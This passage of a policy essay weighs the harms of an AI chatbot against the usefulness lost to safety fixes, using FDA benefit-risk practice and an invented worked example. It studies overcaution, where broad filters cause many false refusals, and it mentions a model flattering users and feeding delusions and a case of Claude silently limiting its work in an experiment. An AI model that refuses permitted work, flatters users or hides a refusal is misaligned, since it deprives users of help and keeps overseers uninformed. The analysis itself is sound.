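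The agency's advice on medical devices is closer to the problem of a safety fix, because it deals with faulty products that patients already use. *Factors to Consider Regarding Benefit-Risk in Medical Device Product Availability* (2016) directs officials to ask whether patients are better off with the device or without it, whether anything could replace it, and whether patients who want to keep it understand the risks.

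One of its illustrative cases is an implant that reduced blood clots by more than 80%. Surgeons had implanted 3,000 and reported three malfunctions, which caused blood loss but no serious injury. Taking the product off the market would have cancelled hundreds of operations, and no comparable treatment existed. The manufacturer proposed to warn users and keep monitoring the implant while it looked for a lasting solution. The FDA rated the benefits as high and the additional risks as low.

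AI companies wrote their published safety frameworks for much larger dangers. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes them as extra scrutiny only for the most severe, large-scale risks. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares twelve developers' policies, which all aim to keep such risks at an acceptable level. In OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, one example of severe harm is a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. A model that contributed to 400 deaths a year in separate conversations would not fit that example.

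To decide whether a remaining risk is acceptable, OpenAI considers the scale and probability of the harm, adds a safety margin, and checks that its safeguards are proportionate. This test leaves out what users would lose. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, the company's separate Preparedness Framework covers a capability only if the danger is plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible. A chatbot's tendency to flatter users would probably not count as novel, however much harm it did.

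Anthropic has moved closer to weighing benefits. Its original policy, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes it, was to pause development if the company could not put adequate protections in place. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, and in version 3.1 it argued that a pause by one developer could let the least careful ones set the pace. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* now calls for a "risk-benefit determination", which explains whether the benefits justify the risks. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy make the final decision.

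In August Anthropic concluded that its continued AI development passed a cost-benefit test. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) objects that the company "cannot be objective about this". Most of the benefits he lists from Anthropic's report concern the company's influence on the industry, such as its support for safety laws, and don't help to decide how much a biologist loses when a filter blocks a question.

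### Where the comparison with drugs fails

The FDA approves a drug for a stated use after the manufacturer has provided substantial evidence that it works. Nobody has run comparable trials of ChatGPT, which people use to write code, do homework and cope with grief. An official deciding GPT-4o's future would have had some estimates of harm but almost no measurement of benefit. That gap could bias the decision against the model if the official treated unmeasured benefit as zero, or in its favor if the official took users' praise at face value.

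A patient usually has a doctor who can watch for side effects and stop the treatment, whereas most chatbot users decide alone. The risks of a drug also fall mainly on the person who takes it, though FDA does consider other people when it assesses vaccines or opioid painkillers. Finally, attackers look for ways around a filter, while a drug's side effects don't change in response to a warning label.

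In other respects, AI companies have more freedom than drug makers. An AI company can adjust a filter for everyone overnight or loosen it for particular users, while a drug maker can't alter a pill after someone has bought it. In a 2024 plan, Anthropic (2026) described relaxing its safeguards for partners after checking their trustworthiness and the value of their work. These options make it harder for a company to justify considering only full access or none.

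The FDA also judges other organisations' products, while an AI company usually judges its own. Regulators' methods are therefore most useful to AI companies as a list of questions to answer in writing. Using these methods can't give a company the missing measurements or make its judgement independent.

### A worked example with invented numbers

In an example with invented figures, a model has 800,000 weekly users and contributes to eight serious cases a week, such as suicide attempts that its answers made more likely. The company could choose a broad fix that blocks most conversations about distress, or a narrow one that acts only on signs of immediate danger.

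| Choice | Serious cases prevented per week | Added false refusals per week | False refusals per case prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow fix | 4 | 16,000 | 4,000 |
| Broad fix | 4.8 | 320,000 | about 67,000 |
| Moving from narrow to broad | 0.8 | 304,000 | 380,000 |

The broad fix would prevent 4.8 cases, with an average of 67,000 false refusals for each. Because the narrow fix would already prevent four of those cases, the company should ask whether preventing the other 0.8 is worth another 304,000 false refusals, or 380,000 for each additional case. The average user would get about one false refusal a year under the narrow fix and 21 under the broad one.

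Whether 380,000 refusals is too many depends on how much users lose from each one and how severe the prevented cases are. If each refusal wastes five minutes, the total is about 32,000 hours, or 16 years of full-time work. Many people would accept that loss to save a young person's life, but not to spare someone a crisis that passes within weeks. A company has to make this judgement, and it can set its limit in advance.

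The number of serious cases is hard to estimate, since rare harms take so long to detect. If the estimate is wrong by a factor of ten but each fix still prevents the same share of cases, the costs change as follows:

| Actual serious cases per week | False refusals per case, narrow fix | False refusals per extra case, moving to broad |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 40,000 | 3.8 million |
| 8 | 4,000 | 380,000 |
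| 80 | 400 | 38,000 |

A company willing to accept 100,000 false refusals per case would choose the narrow fix in the first two rows and the broad fix in the third. One willing to accept only 20,000 would make no fix in the first row and choose the narrow one in the others. The narrow fix is the best choice in four of these six combinations.

If all three rows were equally likely, the company should use their average, 29.6 cases a week, rather than the middle row. The average is higher because the highest possibility adds far more than the lowest takes away. Moving to the broad fix would then cause about 103,000 false refusals for each extra case prevented, close to the first company's limit. This kind of uncertainty strengthens the case for caution even when the estimate is as likely to be too high as too low.

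The decision also depends on the estimate of how many cases each fix prevents. If the narrow fix prevented two of eight weekly cases instead of four, the lost use for each extra case prevented by moving to the broad fix would fall from 380,000 to about 109,000. Testing the narrow fix on difficult conversations could therefore change the decision as much as a better count of the victims would.

### Objections to adding up harms and benefits

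A death may not be comparable to five wasted minutes. No one who gets a false refusal has as serious a complaint as someone who dies, and it can seem wrong to let many small complaints outweigh one grave one. On this view, the company should choose the broad fix however many false refusals it causes.

Applied consistently, the view would require the company to withdraw the model, whatever its users lost, because even the broad fix leaves 3.2 serious cases a week. Societies don't apply this standard to other useful things. They allow cars, for example, although cars kill people and many journeys are only for convenience.

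The comparison also looks different to a single user who doesn't know who will be harmed. Compared with the narrow fix, the broad one would give this user about 20 more false refusals a year and reduce the yearly risk of a serious case by about one in 19,000. People can weigh this trade-off for themselves without comparing one person's death with another's inconvenience, and some would accept the refusals. This argument is weaker when a few vulnerable users face most of the risk, and it fails when the victims are not users.

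The objection does count against reducing everything to one score. The FDA calls its assessment a "qualitative, subjective judgment" and uses calculations to inform the decision but not to determine it. An AI company could do the same by publishing the number of cases prevented and the number of false refusals separately, and explaining why it prefers one combination to another.

Another objection is that a benefit may deserve little weight if it comes from the harmful trait itself. This would apply to GPT-4o if it comforted people by agreeing with them and its agreement also fed some users' delusions.

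A benefit still counts when it has the same cause as a harm. Chemotherapy can damage healthy cells through the same process that kills a tumour, and patients still gain from it. FDA reviewers ask whether the patients most likely to suffer serious side effects are also the most likely to benefit, which can happen when both effects come from the drug's intended action. For an AI model, the answer helps show whether a narrower fix could protect some people without taking the benefit from others. A company that has already counted the delusions as a harm would count them twice if it also discounted the comfort because it has the same source.

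Some benefits deserve less weight because users would not want them if they knew the truth. Someone who enjoyed a chatbot's praise for a hopeless business plan loses little of value when the flattery stops. But someone who practised conversation with a warm chatbot and then made friends gained something real, even if the same warmth harmed another person. A company could ask users whether they would still value the benefit if they knew how the model produced it, but users attached to the chatbot might say yes regardless, so the company would also need to know how they were sleeping, working and getting on with other people.

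A real benefit may not justify a harm if it is too small or if the people who would benefit are too hard to identify. The FDA, for example, would not approve a drug that did more harm than good overall just because some patients wanted it, if most would gain little and nobody could predict who would gain more.

The third objection is that false refusals can cause serious harm too. A parent may ask whether a child has swallowed a dangerous dose of medicine, or an administrator may need help closing a security hole during an attack. Counting those refusals as five lost minutes would badly understate the damage. The FDA similarly counts both kinds of error in diagnostic tests as risks, because a false alarm can lead to needless treatment and a missed disease can go untreated.

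The objection is correct, and a company can answer it by counting the serious consequences of refusals as serious cases. In the worked example, moving to the broad fix prevents 0.8 more serious cases and adds 304,000 false refusals. If one in 380,000 of those refusals led to an equally serious harm, the move would cause as many serious cases as it prevents. If only the 1% of refusals that concerned urgent medical or security questions could lead to such harm, the break-even rate would be one in 3,800 of these. A company can make this calculation without a common scale for deaths and inconveniences, because the calculation compares serious harms with each other.

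The narrow fix would cancel its own benefit only if one false refusal in 4,000 led to a serious harm, a much higher rate than for the broad fix. Nobody appears to have published an estimate of the actual rate. It may be very low, because many people can find the same information elsewhere or call a doctor. But a company choosing the broad fix would be relying on the rate being very low, so it should at least examine a sample of refused requests and contact some of the users.

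### Duties that don't depend on the numbers

Whichever fix the company chooses, it has an obligation to tell users when a restriction has affected their answer. Lambert and Willison argued for this after Anthropic hid a limit in Fable 5, and Abraham and Bucknall want companies to log changes to filters and system prompts. Mowshowitz makes a related argument about an internal safety experiment in which Claude worked on existing ways of making a model misbehave but did not try to invent new ones. Anthropic's staff discovered this only three days later. He argues that a model should be free to refuse but should say that it is refusing.

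Users and outsiders can't judge how much usefulness a restriction removes if they can't see it, so companies shouldn't treat disclosure as just another benefit to trade away. The duty to disclose has limits, since a detailed explanation could help an attacker get past a filter. Anthropic's rules for its public risk reports suggest a workable compromise. Anthropic may remove details for public safety, but it promises to disclose that each omission exists. A company could likewise tell users that a filter had acted without revealing what triggered it.

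Users should also be able to retrieve their work, including conversations, prompts, stored memories and the data they supplied for fine-tuning. This duty has fewer advocates. Frimpong's proposal to preserve a withdrawn system's records comes closest, though its main purpose is later review. Users have a claim to this material because much of it is their own and they need it to move to another model. The company can usually provide it without running the dangerous model again, and could still withhold the few files that would help someone cause serious harm.

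A company should also record why it made the fix and what would lead it to reconsider. Otherwise, a temporary restriction can become permanent because nobody has the job of reviewing it. OpenAI already does something similar when it accepts a risk, by documenting the conditions under which its justification might no longer hold.

The length of notice, the strictness of a filter and the time an old version stays available do depend on the numbers. Platformer's call for several months' notice is reasonable when a company retires a model because of low use, since the delay mainly costs money. In the worked example, three months' notice before the narrow fix would allow about 52 serious cases that the fix could have prevented. The company should make that fix at once and give users longer to retrieve their work.
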